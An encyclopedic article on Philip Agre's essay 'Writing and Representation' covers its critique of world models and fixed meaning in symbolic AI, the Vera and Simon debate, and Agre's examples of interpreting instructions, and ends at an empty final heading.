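# Philip Agre's "Writing and Representation"

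## The essay, its author and its two publications

*Writing and Representation* is an essay by Philip E. Agre, an American researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) who later became a well-known critic of the field. It first circulated in September 1988 as a working paper of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A chapter with the same title appeared in *Narrative Intelligence* (2003), a collection on AI and storytelling.

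Agre argues that AI took its idea of mental representation from marks on paper and learned the wrong lesson from them. Programs of the time stored symbols that stay in place, keep their shape and can be moved anywhere unaltered. Paper is good at preserving symbols in this way, but he thinks a head is not. The lesson he draws instead is that a reader has to work out, in each new situation, what in the surroundings the text refers to. He holds that the same is true of words people only say silently to themselves.

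Following directions to a party involves the kind of work Agre means. A reader told to "bear left" at an irregular junction in Boston may find that more than one street fits, and whoever wrote the directions could not know exactly where the reader would be standing or whether the sun would be in the reader's eyes.

### Agre in 1988

Agre was about to finish his doctorate when the paper came out. He had begun in mathematics and moved into computing because computing work helped pay for his education. At the AI Laboratory, he and another doctoral student, David Chapman, started under Michael Brady. When Brady left for Oxford, they moved to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who gave them a fair amount of freedom.

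Agre (1985) had already written about everyday activity in *The Structures of Everyday Life*, a write-up of a talk on common-sense reasoning that he had given at the laboratory. He proposed that computing gives people a vocabulary for observing themselves, and that with some practice they can uncover their own models of everyday activities and so supply evidence for theories of the mind. The 1988 essay keeps the self-observation but no longer uses the word "models" so freely. Most of its evidence consists of small things that happened to Agre in his car, in his office or on a running track.

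Agre and Chapman argued against the view that thinking is a separate stage between perception and action. On his website Meaningness, Chapman describes their 1986 paper, "Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity", as practically identical to a 2015 survey of embodied cognition, the idea that thinking depends heavily on the body's interactions with its surroundings. In 1987 they published a conference paper on Pengi, a program that played a video game. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988), a laboratory memo from the same month as the essay, discusses the uses of plans.

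Agre submitted his thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre 1988), on 12 October, a few weeks later. In it he objects that computational theories of action explain the order in human activity as the result of building and running program-like plans, and leave contingency and improvisation at the margins. The essay on writing is a side product of this larger effort, and Agre tells readers that it might help to know the joint papers first. He also warns them not to confuse the essay's subject, symbols of the kind found in ordinary language, with the "indexical-functional representation" that he and Chapman had used in their published work, which identifies a thing by its place and role relative to the agent. He is not sure that the entities in that earlier scheme should be called representations at all.

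### Symbolic AI and the world model

The theories of representation that Agre had learned in school belonged to symbolic AI, the dominant approach when he trained, which builds intelligence out of programs that manipulate explicit structures of symbols. Its practitioners disagreed among themselves, notably the "neats", who wanted tidy formal theories, and the "scruffies", who preferred to build whatever worked. Grand Text Auto (2008), a group blog on computing and narrative, observes that both camps described their programs in terms taken from human life, such as beliefs, goals, plans and rules. Later critics grouped both camps under the name "classical AI" or "good old-fashioned AI". The same post counts Agre among the critics who place themselves inside AI and object that symbolic techniques give an inaccurate account of how humans operate.

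Suppose a household robot's memory contains two lines, `(in key drawer)` and `(on cup table)`, and a rule that says how to get a thing from a container, which is to open the container and take the thing out. If the owner wants the key, the program matches the rule against the first line, fills the rule's blanks with "key" and "drawer", and produces a plan to open the drawer and take the key. The robot doesn't have to look at the drawer to make this plan. A separate process must keep the lines true by updating them whenever something moves. If a visitor pockets the key unseen, the program will keep producing the same plan.

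Each line in that memory is a representation in the ordinary sense, something that stands for something else. Together the lines form a small world model, a structure inside the system that its builders intend to mirror the state of the world and that the program uses in place of the world. By Agre's rough definition, the model's structure has a systematic, objective and analogical relationship to states of affairs outside, and reasoning about the world consists of inspecting and manipulating the model. He mockingly calls this inner copy the orbiculus, from the Latin for "little world".

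Agre sets out to oppose two ideas, the world model and semantics. He uses "semantics" to mean the view that a representation has a meaning regardless of who uses it, where, with what attitudes and during what activity. He grants that neither idea is universal in the field and that people use both terms in various ways.

Agre reserves "representation" for the material object, such as a sheet of paper, a speech signal or an image on a screen. He calls the configuration of symbols that the object carries a "text", even when someone speaks it aloud. He says he picked up this usage from contemporary French philosophy, and he hopes that the exposure has not spoiled his prose for a technical audience. His prototype throughout is natural language, including the "internal speech" in which people talk to themselves. Including internal speech matters because a theory confined to paper would not cover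 the symbols that AI placed inside the head.

### The working paper

Working Paper 315 is about forty pages long. The laboratory produced the series for internal circulation. According to a standard notice at the front, such papers may be too preliminary or too detailed for formal publication, and the laboratory does not intend others to cite them in the literature.

The introduction is the longest part. In it, Agre says what he opposes and what he proposes, and works through four examples: the directions in Boston, a search for a friend's house, a lesson in folding paper cranes, and his experience of teaching beginners to program. Nine notes follow, which he describes as "fairly independent". In the first, he attacks world models. In the second, on writing as a metaphor for representation, he makes what he calls a first attempt at defining his thesis. The third is about a videotape of two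 men assembling a sofa from a kit.

The remaining six are stories:

- somebody at the laboratory puts the wrong toner in a photocopier;
- Agre, aged seventeen and new to driving, misreads a road sign;
- an attendant shouts instructions to an audience that has not yet seen the room she is describing;
- Agre loses count, once of the sections in a document and once of his laps on a track;
- he turns to the wrong page of the Sunday *Boston Globe*;
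- he keeps opening the wrong drawer of his own file cabinet.

Whether or not they are independent, the notes from the sofa onward move from public texts to private ones. They start with texts that anyone present could read, on a sheet of instructions, a bottle and a road sign. The next text is a sentence that people could only hear. In the last three notes, the text is something Agre remembers, or merely supposes, having said to himself. He has the most to prove in these three, because a defender of symbolic AI could accept everything he says about the sofa and the road sign and still hold that symbols in the head work differently.

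In a short closing statement, "What I'm trying to figure out here", Agre takes up a difficulty that the notes create. People would never get anything done if they had to interpret every text from scratch at every moment, yet most of daily life is routine. Agre provisionally answers that people build up habits of interpretation, which spare them most of the effort but can go wrong when circumstances change.

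Agre calls the ideas and the exposition "only moderately polished" and concedes "their lack of worked-out technical proposals". He circulated them anyway because he thought they put into words some concerns that had become widespread in AI over the previous couple of years. He calls the note against world models "fairly glib". The stories are meant to lead readers to notice similar things in their own use of instructions, signs and reminders, and Agre expects that kind of noticing to help computational research. He denies that their purpose is to prove any general proposition.

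These admissions limit what critics can fairly demand of the paper and what admirers can claim for it. Agre describes no program of his own that does what he says people do, and he reports no experiment. The reference list includes an unpublished manuscript by Chapman on a system for "situated instruction use", so a technical counterpart existed in some form. Agre wanted to turn philosophical answers back into technical practice but writes that he did not yet understand how.

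### What "writing" means in the title

Agre uses "writing" in the title chiefly to mean texts on paper as a model for representation in general, though a reader could easily take it to mean how AI researchers write. He thinks this model can be used badly or well. The bad way focuses on the physical properties of paper, which programmers then reproduced in their data structures. The good way starts from someone with a recipe in a kitchen. The page and the kitchen are both outside the cook, who has to work to connect them.

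Agre remarks in passing that this second way is close to what the French philosopher Jacques Derrida means by "writing", and that the word has caused much confusion among people who take it in the first way. Agre's argument does not depend on Derrida.

How researchers write is a minor theme of the essay. Agre puts technical words such as 'content', 'structure' and 'world' in single quotation marks, and explains that he wants colleagues to hear them for a moment as ordinary English, with their history and metaphors. This anticipates what he would later call critical technical practice, technical work that includes examining its own assumptions, metaphors and history.

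### The 2003 book

Marc Davis and Michael Travers, two students at the MIT Media Lab, started a reading group there and called its subject "narrative intelligence". The group lasted for years and drew people from AI, literary theory, media studies and interface design. In November 1999 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium of the same name, and the book grew out of it.

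The book's editors, Michael Mateas and Phoebe Sengers, had also introduced the symposium papers. That introduction, *Narrative Intelligence* (Mateas and Sengers, 1998), has a copyright date one year before the meeting. It traces AI's interest in stories to Roger Schank's group at Yale in the 1970s. The Yale researchers held that nobody can determine the meaning of a sentence in isolation, because it depends on the surrounding sentences, prior experience and a larger context. Agre could have agreed with that, but the researchers supplied the missing context as more stored symbols, and he opposed that kind of system. Their program SAM, for example, relied on "scripts", structures that set down the typical chain of causes in a stereotyped situation. Such programs worked only in very limited domains, and Mateas and Sengers judge that adding enough knowledge to make them general would probably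 have become infeasible.

The book has eighteen chapters. In *Narrative Intelligence at Last*, a notice on Grand Text Auto, Montfort (2003) reports that the book supplements the symposium papers with other selections. Agre's essay is evidently one of these additions, since Mateas and Sengers discuss no paper by him in their survey of the symposium. The psychologist Jerome Bruner's "The narrative construction of reality", a 1991 journal article, appears to be another. Montfort counted the theoretical discussions by Agre and Bruner among the collection's high points.

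*Writing and Representation* is chapter 17, on pages 281 to 303, in the fourth and last part, "Analyzing the Stories We Tell". The only other chapter in that part is by Warren Sack, on stories and social networks. The symposium introduction may explain why the editors put the essay there. In it, Mateas and Sengers described researchers who study the stories people in AI tell about their own work, because they believe better self-understanding will lead to better research. They cited Agre's book *Computation and Human Experience* (1997) as an example. That description fits the book better than the 1988 essay, whose stories are mostly about things like toner and file drawers.

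By 2003 Agre was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. The list of recent publications on his home page there includes the chapter but not the 1988 working paper, so a reader who starts from the list could easily mistake the essay for a late work. The working paper is free to read, but the publisher provides the chapter and the editors' introduction to the book only under licence. Without the licensed text, a reader can't tell what Agre cut or changed for the book, so it is safest to attribute the working paper's wording only to the 1988 version.

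## The case against world models and fixed meanings

### The two targets

Agre uses "semantics" for the view that a representation's meaning is independent of its user. He says people who hold this view often treat meaning as a systematic, objective relationship between the representation and states of affairs in the world. On this view, the line `(in key drawer)` in the household robot's memory means the same thing no matter who owns the memory or what they are doing. His main example is the model theory of first-order logic, which gives sentences their meaning by assigning objects to names and sets of objects to predicates, without reference to a user.

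Agre's objection to world models, the internal structures that a program inspects instead of the world, is partly practical. He says that people who build them regularly have to choose between assumptions that are too restrictive and computations that require too many resources.

Symbolic AI usually combined world models with fixed meanings, but the two ideas are separable. A printed train timetable has a fixed meaning in roughly this sense, but it isn't in anyone's head. Agre and Chapman's game-playing program Pengi kept track of "the bee chasing me", which is inside the machine but has no meaning independent of the player. An argument against one idea is therefore not necessarily an argument against the other.

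Agre's direct complaint about semantics is that positing a correspondence between the name "John" and the man John is "no help at all", because it gives no account of the work of relating one to the other. He faults logic-based schemes for leaving that work out and says he does not resent their formality.

### The little world in the head

The argument against world models starts from an old dispute in philosophy. Suppose a philosopher explains how people see a cat by proposing that the mind builds an inner likeness of it. A critic replies that the likeness is useless until somebody looks at it and recognises a cat. The theory then needs a homunculus, a "little person" in the head, whose own seeing must be explained. Computing seemed to solve this problem, because a programmer can repeatedly divide the homunculus into simpler parts until no part needs any intelligence.

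Agre thinks this dispute distracts from a better question, which is where the homunculus does its looking. It needs surroundings, and the theory provides them by copying the host's surroundings into the head. Agre calls this copy the orbiculus. A medievalist friend suggested the word because the Latin *orbis* can be extended in the same way as the English "world" in phrases like "the world of a peasant" or "the world of a film director". Breaking the homunculus into simpler parts doesn't remove the orbiculus, because even the simplest parts still operate on a copy of the world.

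Agre finds such copies throughout AI. A world model is one by definition. Some vision researchers described seeing as "inverse optics", in which a program works backwards from the image on the retina to the scene that produced it. Agre objects that this slogan makes completeness the test of success.

Agre also thinks the phrase "reasoning about X" implies an orbiculus, where X might be solid objects or conversations. "Using X" or "working with X" would suggest activity in the world, whereas "reasoning about X" suggests something purely internal. In his experience, researchers who describe their work this way almost always build an all-out representation of X. The phrase is a reasonable clue to what researchers were building in the 1980s, but the wording alone proves little, since someone could reason about a room with only three facts about it in memory.

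### The derailleur

An obvious objection is that people can think about things that aren't in front of them. Agre uses "mentalism" for the outlook that most easily explains this ability. On this view, a person reasons about a derailleur, the mechanism that moves a bicycle chain between gears, in the same way whether it is on the table or in the next room. Either way the person consults an inner model, and having the derailleur present only helps with building that model.

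Agre says that common experience contradicts the idea that people learn by building models. The first several times people try to reason about a derailleur, they need one in front of them to poke at and take apart. Agre had taken apart and reassembled several, yet when he sat down with his notebook, he could not work out how a derailleur changes gears or even list its parts. He had "the rough idea", and was confident that he could do both right away if someone gave him a derailleur. If people learn by building models, he asks, why weren't several derailleurs enough, or even one?

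The answers Agre usually hears are that the model decays or that the head lacks capacity. He calls this the "gratuitous deficit response". He objects that theorists start by assuming that the mind has an encoding of every salient fact, which makes reasoning easy to explain. When people then do worse than the theory predicts, the theorists add a defect to lower the prediction, without admitting that anything is fundamentally wrong.

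That is a fair complaint against anyone who adds the decay afterwards, but it has little force against a psychologist who states the limits of memory in advance and measures them separately. The episode refutes the idea that handling an object leaves a person with a complete model they can consult anywhere. Partial models remain possible, and Agre's "rough idea" might be one. He may also have stored more than he could describe, and needed the object as a cue to recall it.

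Not all defenders of symbolic AI believed in complete models. Vera and Simon (1993), defending the symbolic approach in *Situated Action*, expect the internal representation of a real scene to be "highly incomplete" and possibly inaccurate. They also report that if someone carries a chimpanzee through familiar ground to a place with hidden food, it will later take the most direct way back to the food, whatever route the person took. This is difficult to explain without some stored layout.

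Retreating to partial models is risky, though, because if any stored trace counts as a model, the claim that people have models has very little content. In a 1997 chapter about his years in AI, Agre observes that researchers could stretch "model" to cover any proposed alternative, so denying that knowledge consists in a world model made almost no sense to them.

In Agre's own proposal, people also store something in their heads. He suggests that what they store may be biased towards the particular things they had to remember during the activity, and may depend on their goals at the time. This should be testable. Someone who has only opened derailleurs to clean them should remember where the grit collects better than how the spring works, and there would be no reason to expect that difference if memories simply decayed. Agre describes no such test, and calls the question "complicated and messy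 and poorly worked out".

### Paper as the pattern for symbols

Agre's second argument is about the kind of symbol that AI researchers supposed was in the head. He lists six properties that most researchers assumed symbols had, and points out that writing on paper has all six.

| Property | Meaning | Text on paper | Spoken sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A thing, as opposed to an event or process | Yes | No |
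| Passive | Does nothing of its own accord | Yes | Yes |
| Static | Stays as it is until something changes it | Yes | No, it fades at once |
| Structured | Consists of discrete elements in a significant arrangement | Yes | Only roughly |
| Visible | A user can inspect it without altering it | Yes | Only while it lasts |
| Portable | A user can carry it anywhere undamaged | Yes | No |

Agre says that most of the six properties are weak or missing in speech, because utterances "evaporate" and divide into discrete elements only with some wishful abstraction. He does not discuss each property separately, so the rest of the last column goes beyond what he says. A tape recording would fit the list nearly as well as paper, which suggests that the list describes durable storage in general. Agre needs historical evidence to show that AI took its idea of a symbol from writing in particular.

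Agre takes part of this argument from the linguist Roy Harris, who argued that philosophy and linguistics focused on the aspects of speech that writing preserves. A textbook might ask readers to suppose that John says to Mary, "Please close the window", and treat this as a sufficient description of the event. The description leaves out John's tone of voice, intonation and timing, where he is standing in relation to Mary and the window, what his face and hands are doing, and whether he has caught her eye. If the room has two windows, where he is looking could show which one he means.

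Agre adds that when scholars invent such scenes in writing, nobody ever specifies the missing details, so theories come to depend on the distinctions that writing captures. This also helps explain why fixed meanings seem plausible. When John's position and gaze are left out, only the wording remains, and it is natural to look for the whole meaning there.

### Did symbolic programming come from scratch paper?

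Agre writes that AI inherited this habit by many routes, but he singles out the moment when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the field's two founders, invented symbolic programming. They studied tasks whose only "world" is a sheet of scratch paper, such as cryptarithmetic, in which the solver works out which digit each letter in a sum stands for.

Newell modelled the solver as a production system, a set of rules that each trigger an action when some condition holds. His models used the same mechanism for the paper and the solver's short-term memory, and they had no process for reading the page, since everything on it was automatically available to the rules. Agre concludes that scratch paper considerably influenced Newell's idea of short-term memory. He says that Newell and Simon then invented symbolic programming to implement these models, and that later AI languages kept the same paper-like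 structures.

The dates do not fit this account well. The biographical memoir *Allen Newell* traces list processing to a series of Information Processing Languages introduced between 1956 and 1959. Newell's group used list processing to program the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Production systems belong to a later phase, so features of the later models can't explain why the earlier languages had lists. *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), an *AI Magazine* article on Newell's career, quotes his autobiography, which mentions production systems alongside the theory of human problem solving that he and Simon published as a book in 1972.

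There is also a more ordinary explanation. *A Fortran-Compiled List-Processing Language*, an early programming article, describes the problem that Newell, Simon and their collaborator Shaw faced. They couldn't predict how long each list would grow. Reserving a large block of storage for every list would soon use up the machine's fast memory, and a program could still fail because one list overflowed while most of the storage was empty. So they simulated a kind of associative memory, in which a list could grow into more registers as needed. Paper could still have influenced the design, but the storage problem is enough to explain it.

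Agre's weaker claim, that early AI did not clearly distinguish representations on the page from those in the mind, has much better support. Simon himself conceded it, writing with Vera that early AI paid little attention to the difference between internal and external representations, and that readers could take the disks and pegs in one of their puzzle programs as either. Anderson (1993) finds the same ambiguity in a basic term of Newell and Simon's theory, the "state" of a problem, which could mean the external situation or the solver's internal coding of it.

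Newell and Simon did, however, distinguish external memory from internal memory in theory, even if their programs made little use of the distinction. Murdock's (1997) summary of one of their papers lists "external memory", such as notes, alongside short-term and long-term memory. Agre's 1997 chapter makes the safer claim that proving a theorem in the head differs from proving it on paper, but that researchers could ignore the difference in such formal tasks because the mental version captured everything that mattered to the result.

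### What pointers cost

Lists depend on pointers, which are stored memory addresses that let one piece of data refer to another. In a language such as Lisp, pointers supply the six properties. A process reaches an object by following a pointer, pointers link the parts of a structure, and a program can "transport" a structure by passing its address. Any part of a structure can point to any object in the machine, and can point to a different one a moment later. Agre argues that this freedom has two drawbacks.

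One problem is physical. A program may need to link any two pieces of data, but a machine takes up space and its wires can't join everything to everything else, so it has to compensate for the missing connections. On a machine with a single processor, related data can be scattered across memory, and the machine may waste time moving blocks between fast and slow storage, which engineers call "thrashing". Programmers then add more machinery to regroup the data. On a parallel machine, the processors have to pass messages and coordinate their access to memory. Researchers generally imagined the brain as simple units with fixed, local connections, and pointers are poorly suited to such hardware.

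For an algorithm that has to be ready for whatever it finds, each pointer also multiplies the number of cases. A pointer puts very few limits on what it can lead to, just as a blank patch of paper can take any symbol. If a structure has ten pointers and each can lead to any of five kinds of object, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. Agre blames the arbitrariness of pointers for the exponential terms that keep turning up in analyses of programs general enough to account for human reasoning.

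These are problems with one way of building symbols. Working computers routinely meet the physical demands of pointers, so those demands count against pointers in brains much more than against pointers in robots. The combinatorial problem may not come from pointers. In his 1997 chapter, Agre describes a more general trade-off, in which matching and inference become harder as a representation language offers more ways to express equivalent ideas. A system without pointers would face the same difficulty if it had to handle the same range of descriptions.

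Agre's further argument would hold even if pointers took no resources to implement. A process inside a robot would still have to relate a stored symbol to the present situation. Agre says this process has the same relation to the symbol as a whole person has to a sheet of paper, so putting the text inside the head does not make the problem of rational action any smaller.

This brings back the homunculus. One can again reply that a rule that fires when it matches a pattern needs no understanding, but this works only if somebody has already settled, by design or by training, which situations count as a match. Agre says the theory of fixed meanings leaves out this part of the problem.

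### Vera and Simon's defence

Simon himself answered this line of work in the journal *Cognitive Science*, with his Carnegie Mellon colleague Alonso Vera. They criticised "situated action", a family of views that explain people's behaviour by their interaction with their immediate surroundings and doubt that symbols are central to it. They discuss Pengi at length and thank Agre for comments on a draft, but do not cite the 1988 essay.

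Vera and Simon define a symbol as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that can denote something. A pattern denotes a thing if the system can use the pattern to get access to it. By this definition, Pengi is a symbolic program, because "the bee that is chasing me" denotes whichever bee is chasing the penguin at the time.

Vera and Simon's discussion of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle bears more directly on Agre's argument. The player has to move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Vera and Simon write out two sets of rules for doing this. The first uses a list of goals kept in memory and never checks the pegs, so it fails if somebody moves a disk. The second selects the largest disk that is not yet on the final peg and moves it if possible. If another disk is in the way, it selects that one instead. This second set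 stores no picture of the pegs and can carry on after any interruption.

Vera and Simon present this as proof that symbolic systems can perform situated action. The program also solves a standard AI puzzle without a world model in Agre's sense, which supports his case against world models.

They doubt that such methods are enough for harder tasks, and their best evidence is Navlab, a robot vehicle that drove itself along a half-mile suburban course with three intersections. In one version, a neural network followed the road but could not choose to turn left to reach a destination. The vehicle used an internal map for that, along with sensors that measured its location. The map is a partial world model. It shows that builders do not always face the choice Agre describes between crippling assumptions and impossible computation.

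The two sides were closer on meaning than they seemed. Vera and Simon hold that a system's perceptual and motor processes connect its symbols to the environment and so give them meaning. Such meanings depend on a particular agent's equipment, which already differs from the view Agre attacks. Vera and Simon also admit that AI had simulated the perceptual processes only with great difficulty. Those processes include much of what Agre calls the work of relating a text to its surroundings.

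Agre replied in the same issue with *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993). In a 1996 account of the exchange, he called Simon brilliant but said debating with him in print had been frustrating. He thought Vera and Simon treated every departure from mentalism as behaviourism, the school that explains conduct by stimulus and response, and every departure from their idea of objectivity as relativism. He accused them of distortion but not of bad faith. The charge about behaviourism has some basis, since Vera and Simon do remark on how closely situated action resembles it, but the charge does not answer their evidence from Navlab.

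Another reply in the issue, Clancey's *Situated Action* (1993), is closer to the essay's argument about paper. Clancey, who uses the same main title as the article he is answering, rejects the idea that structures in the brain are similar in kind to the symbols people create. *Situated cognition*, a later assessment of the dispute, finds that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims but overlooked an important reading of those claims.

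Other critics thought Agre had kept too much of the old theory. By 1997 he wanted to repair the notion of representation and keep using it. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, considers him still attached to a representational theory of the mind. Masís also reports a similar objection from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought Agre's program turned possibilities for action into objects.

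### World models that networks learn

"World model" now also refers to a structure that a neural network learns in training, which the essay does not consider. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent able to reach a wide range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the orbits of planets. The networks predicted orbits well, but when the researchers adapted them to new physics tasks, they failed to apply Newton's laws and behaved as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for each task. These results can be compared only loosely with Agre's claims, because he was writing about people and hand-built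 programs. The proof counts against the hope that very capable agents could do without models, but Agre's definition requires that the agent inspect its model, and an agent may not inspect the one an outsider can recover. The orbit experiment looks more like his guess about the derailleur, that what remains after practice is tied to the particular task. Neither result bears on the resources that pointers require, because these networks store what they have learned in numerical weights rather than in lists and addresses.

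## How people use instructions

Agre's own proposal starts with someone holding a sheet of instructions in the middle of a job. For this person, what the text refers to is "a fresh problem in every next setting".

Readers work out what instructions mean in their situation by looking around, handling things, trying out different interpretations, watching somebody else or asking for help. Agre says that a text has "play", meaning it can be relevant to a situation in many ways. The more play it has, the less a reader can settle in advance, so he expects readers to put off most of the interpreting until they are in the situation. If meanings were fixed, readers could work them out as soon as they received the text.

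This comparison with writing uses only the reader's position between the page and the surroundings, not the six properties of paper. Someone else with the same sheet and materials would probably do something different, and the same person could probably use the sheet with other materials. Agre concludes that all texts are "fundamentally indeterminate", meaning that a text alone does not determine what it refers to in a situation.

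### A missed turning and a paper crane

Agre's search for a friend's house shows how much work it can take to follow short directions. The friend had written that Agre should drive to some mailboxes, take Upper Big Tree Road, the middle road of a "three-way fork on the right", and stop at the first place on the left, near a white Honda. At the mailboxes Agre saw only two roads on the right. After much backing up and looking around, he decided that a large driveway roughly straight ahead was the third, and took what was now the middle road.

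That road immediately divided into Lower Big Tree Road and Upper Big Tree Road. A large hand-painted sign marked the upper one, but Agre was already looking for a house on the left and did not see the fork. He took the lower road and found a house with a white Honda outside. The car made him reluctant to give up any of his earlier interpretations, even when the steps he found led to the side door of a cluttered garage.

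This is good evidence that using directions takes work. It is weaker evidence that directions are indeterminate, because these included the road name and house number and so had a correct interpretation, which Agre missed.

The lesson on folding paper cranes supports the stronger claim better. The teacher asked her pupils to put a finger in "the pocket" and to make "the legs" skinnier. A paper crane has no legs, and the parts she meant later become its neck and tail. Pupils who knew the ordinary meaning of "legs" still had to work out which parts of the folded paper could count as legs. Pupils who saw the legs first showed the others by holding one in each hand and making them walk.

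### The sofa and the washers

Agre's most detailed case comes from a videotape that other people could check. Barbara Grosz and Candy Sidner had filmed two men, whom he calls John and Paul, assembling a sofa from a kit. Agre watched the tape one evening with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and two other colleagues.

The job takes the men 40 minutes, and they spend the first 12 reading the instructions and relating each line to the parts from the box. They still put some washers in the wrong place, and they discover this much later, when they don't have enough left for the last few parts. The mistake comes from the sentence "Secure each end with 3 1/4" bolts, washers, and nuts," which doesn't specify whether a washer goes under the head of each bolt, under the nut, or under both. The men put washers under both.

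The watchers stepped through the tape frame by frame and found the moment of the mistake. Paul had started on the bolts before John thought the previous step was finished. While John was looking at the instruction sheet, Paul took out a bolt he had already inserted, put a washer on it and put it back. Agre thought this might explain the error, since John could have missed the washer while he was reading.

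Suchman then asked what evidence he had from the tape that a washer under the bolt head was an issue for the two men. It was clearly an issue for the watchers, who knew how the job had turned out. They went back through the tape and found that John and Paul worried about washers under the nuts but never showed any doubt about the bolt heads. John had even read the sentence aloud beforehand without seeming puzzled.

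Suchman had picked up this habit from ethnomethodology, the branch of sociology that studies the methods people use to make sense of situations together. Ethnomethodologists try to separate the interpretations that a recording supports from those that an observer brings to it. They were also interested in instructions themselves. Garfinkel, who founded the approach, gave a lecture in 1992 on what he called "instructed action" and treated rules, recipes and direction maps together.

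Agre concludes that the men used the instruction sheet as "a sort of oracle". When a question came up, they consulted the sheet and worked to find an answer that fitted the parts on the floor. Otherwise, they relied on what they already knew about bolting wood together. The sheet could therefore supplement their competence, but it couldn't correct a mistake they hadn't thought to ask about.

Suchman makes a similar point about plans in *Plans and Situated Actions*. She compares a plan to a map, and argues that it is useful only if people construct a correspondence between it and their activity as they act. Chapman later concluded, in Meaningness' *Instructed activity*, that it is better to say people take instructions into account, because "following" suggests that they simply do what the words specify.

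Agre says that the sentence about bolts is no more ambiguous about washers than about other matters, such as which way the bolts should point or whether to double the nuts. He thinks nobody could finish listing them. But the sheet also had an exploded diagram that resolved the ambiguity about washers by showing none under those bolt heads. The men read the diagram correctly once they knew they were in trouble.

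Someone put laser-printer toner in a laboratory's photocopier, even though the label on the bottle named the right machine. An annoyed secretary blamed ignorance, carelessness or impatience. Agre replies that changing toner takes dozens of moves, each of which could go wrong in dozens of ways, and that no one can check for every possible mistake. A person might even have changed toner correctly for years, until a laser printer arrived in the same room and the words "dry toner" were no longer enough to identify the right bottle. Agre would rather have bottles that fit only one machine than more appeals to be careful.

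### Words people say to themselves

Agre extends the argument to silent speech. He believes that people form their abilities with symbols by taking part in the practices around them, so internal speech arises from speaking and hearing. A phrase said silently should then have the same gaps as one said aloud.

Agre's simplest example is the first time he ran five miles, on a quarter-mile track. He kept count by repeating a number to himself, but when he reached the line he could not tell whether it was the number of laps he had finished or the number he was about to say. To be safe, he ran a couple of extra laps. A program could have kept the count in a variable with a fixed role, such as "laps completed", but Agre says he had only the number, without its role. He may simply have forgotten whether he had already added one for the latest lap, but he could not have worked that out from the number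 either.

In the newspaper story, Agre was reading a book review in the Sunday *Boston Globe* when he came across the continuation of another one and wanted to find its beginning. He knew that all the longer reviews began on the first page of the book section, but he turned to the front of the larger arts section, into which the *Globe* had recently moved the book pages. He suspects that, as part of an old routine, he had told himself to go to "the front of the section", which could now mean either page. An exact internal instruction to go to the first book page would not have caused this mistake.

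However, Agre only inferred from his mistake that he had said the phrase to himself; he did not notice himself saying it. The new arts section had been on his mind since he saw an advertisement for it, and that could have drawn him to its front page even if he had said nothing to himself.

This is also why Agre thinks that a robot gains little by having symbols in its head. If John and Paul had memorised the sentence about bolts word for word, they would still have put the washers in the wrong place. Agre and Chapman concede that relating symbols to objects would be easy if every object had a bar code, but blocks on tables, luggage in airports and turns on highways often take work to tell apart. The concession matters to engineers, who can sometimes change the surroundings to suit the machine, as warehouses do with labels.

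### Why routine is easy

Agre explains why routine needs so little new interpretation by borrowing a technique that other AI researchers invented in the 1970s. The technique stores a link, called a "dependency," between a conclusion and the reasons for it, and brings the conclusion back whenever the same reasons hold again.

In his thesis, Agre gives the example of someone who works out how to flip a pancake on a camping trip. If the mind stored the whole situation, he or she would remember the trick only on another camping trip. A dependency records what the trick relied on, such as the pancake, the spatula and the movement of the wrist, and leaves out the mosquito bites, so the person can use the trick in any kitchen.

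Each link can have positive and negative reasons, and its conclusion holds when the person believes all the positive ones and none of the negative ones. Agre pictures the links as an electrical circuit, in which a change in one belief immediately changes whatever depends on it, without a search through memory for a relevant rule.

People build up habits of interpretation in the same way. The first few times someone hears "turn left", they have to look around and work out which turning to take. The network records the reasons for each step. When the same reasons hold later, the steps follow automatically, and after enough practice the stored methods cover nearly all the left turns in an ordinary day.

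Agre uses the same idea to explain why he kept opening the wrong drawer of his file cabinet. The cabinet had five drawers. For a long time he used only the top three, and the third held copies of papers to give away. The bottom two contained junk, much of it left from the time when he shared the cabinet with a colleague. He then cleared the fourth drawer and put his tax and bank papers there. When he wanted one of these papers, he very often opened the third drawer. His explanation has four steps:

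1. While he used three drawers, he thought of the third as "the bottom drawer". A dependency linked wanting the bottom drawer to opening the third.
2. The link worked only because the third was the lowest drawer in use. This was true every time, so he never recorded it as a reason.
3. He began using the fourth drawer, and "the bottom drawer" now meant that one.
4. He wanted his tax papers and thought of the bottom drawer. All the recorded reasons held, so he opened the third.

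In the notation of the thesis, the old link might be `(<= open-third-drawer (in at-cabinet want-bottom-drawer))`, where the reasons after `in` must hold. Agre could repair it by adding a negative reason, `(out want-personal-papers)`, but he could hardly have added it in advance, because nobody can foresee every such exception. The example in the thesis is the rule that darkness outdoors means night, which fails during a solar eclipse.

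Habit, the obvious rival explanation, doesn't work in its simplest form, because the personal papers had never been in the third drawer, so Agre could not have learned to look for them there. Something must have connected the new task with the old one. It could have been the phrase "the bottom drawer", or it could have been the position of the handle, since the two drawers are next to each other.

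The drawer and newspaper stories also support different conclusions. At the cabinet, Agre kept his old interpretation of the phrase after his surroundings changed, as a theory of stored habits would predict. With the newspaper, his surroundings also changed, but he gave the phrase a new interpretation, even though the old one would still have taken him to the right page. The dependency network in his thesis cannot analyze the parts of a phrase, so a stored link to the book page should have survived the redesign. Agre admits that the two stories together raise "some tough questions". His theory has no rule for when people interpret a phrase afresh and when they rely on habit, so it can be made to fit either mistake afterwards but could not have predicted it.

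An experiment could at least test whether silent phrases cause such errors. Subjects could practise finding things in a cabinet, and the experimenter could then add a new bottom drawer. Repeating an irrelevant word aloud interferes with silent speech, so if the phrases cause the errors, subjects should make fewer of them when they do this while searching.

### What the words contribute

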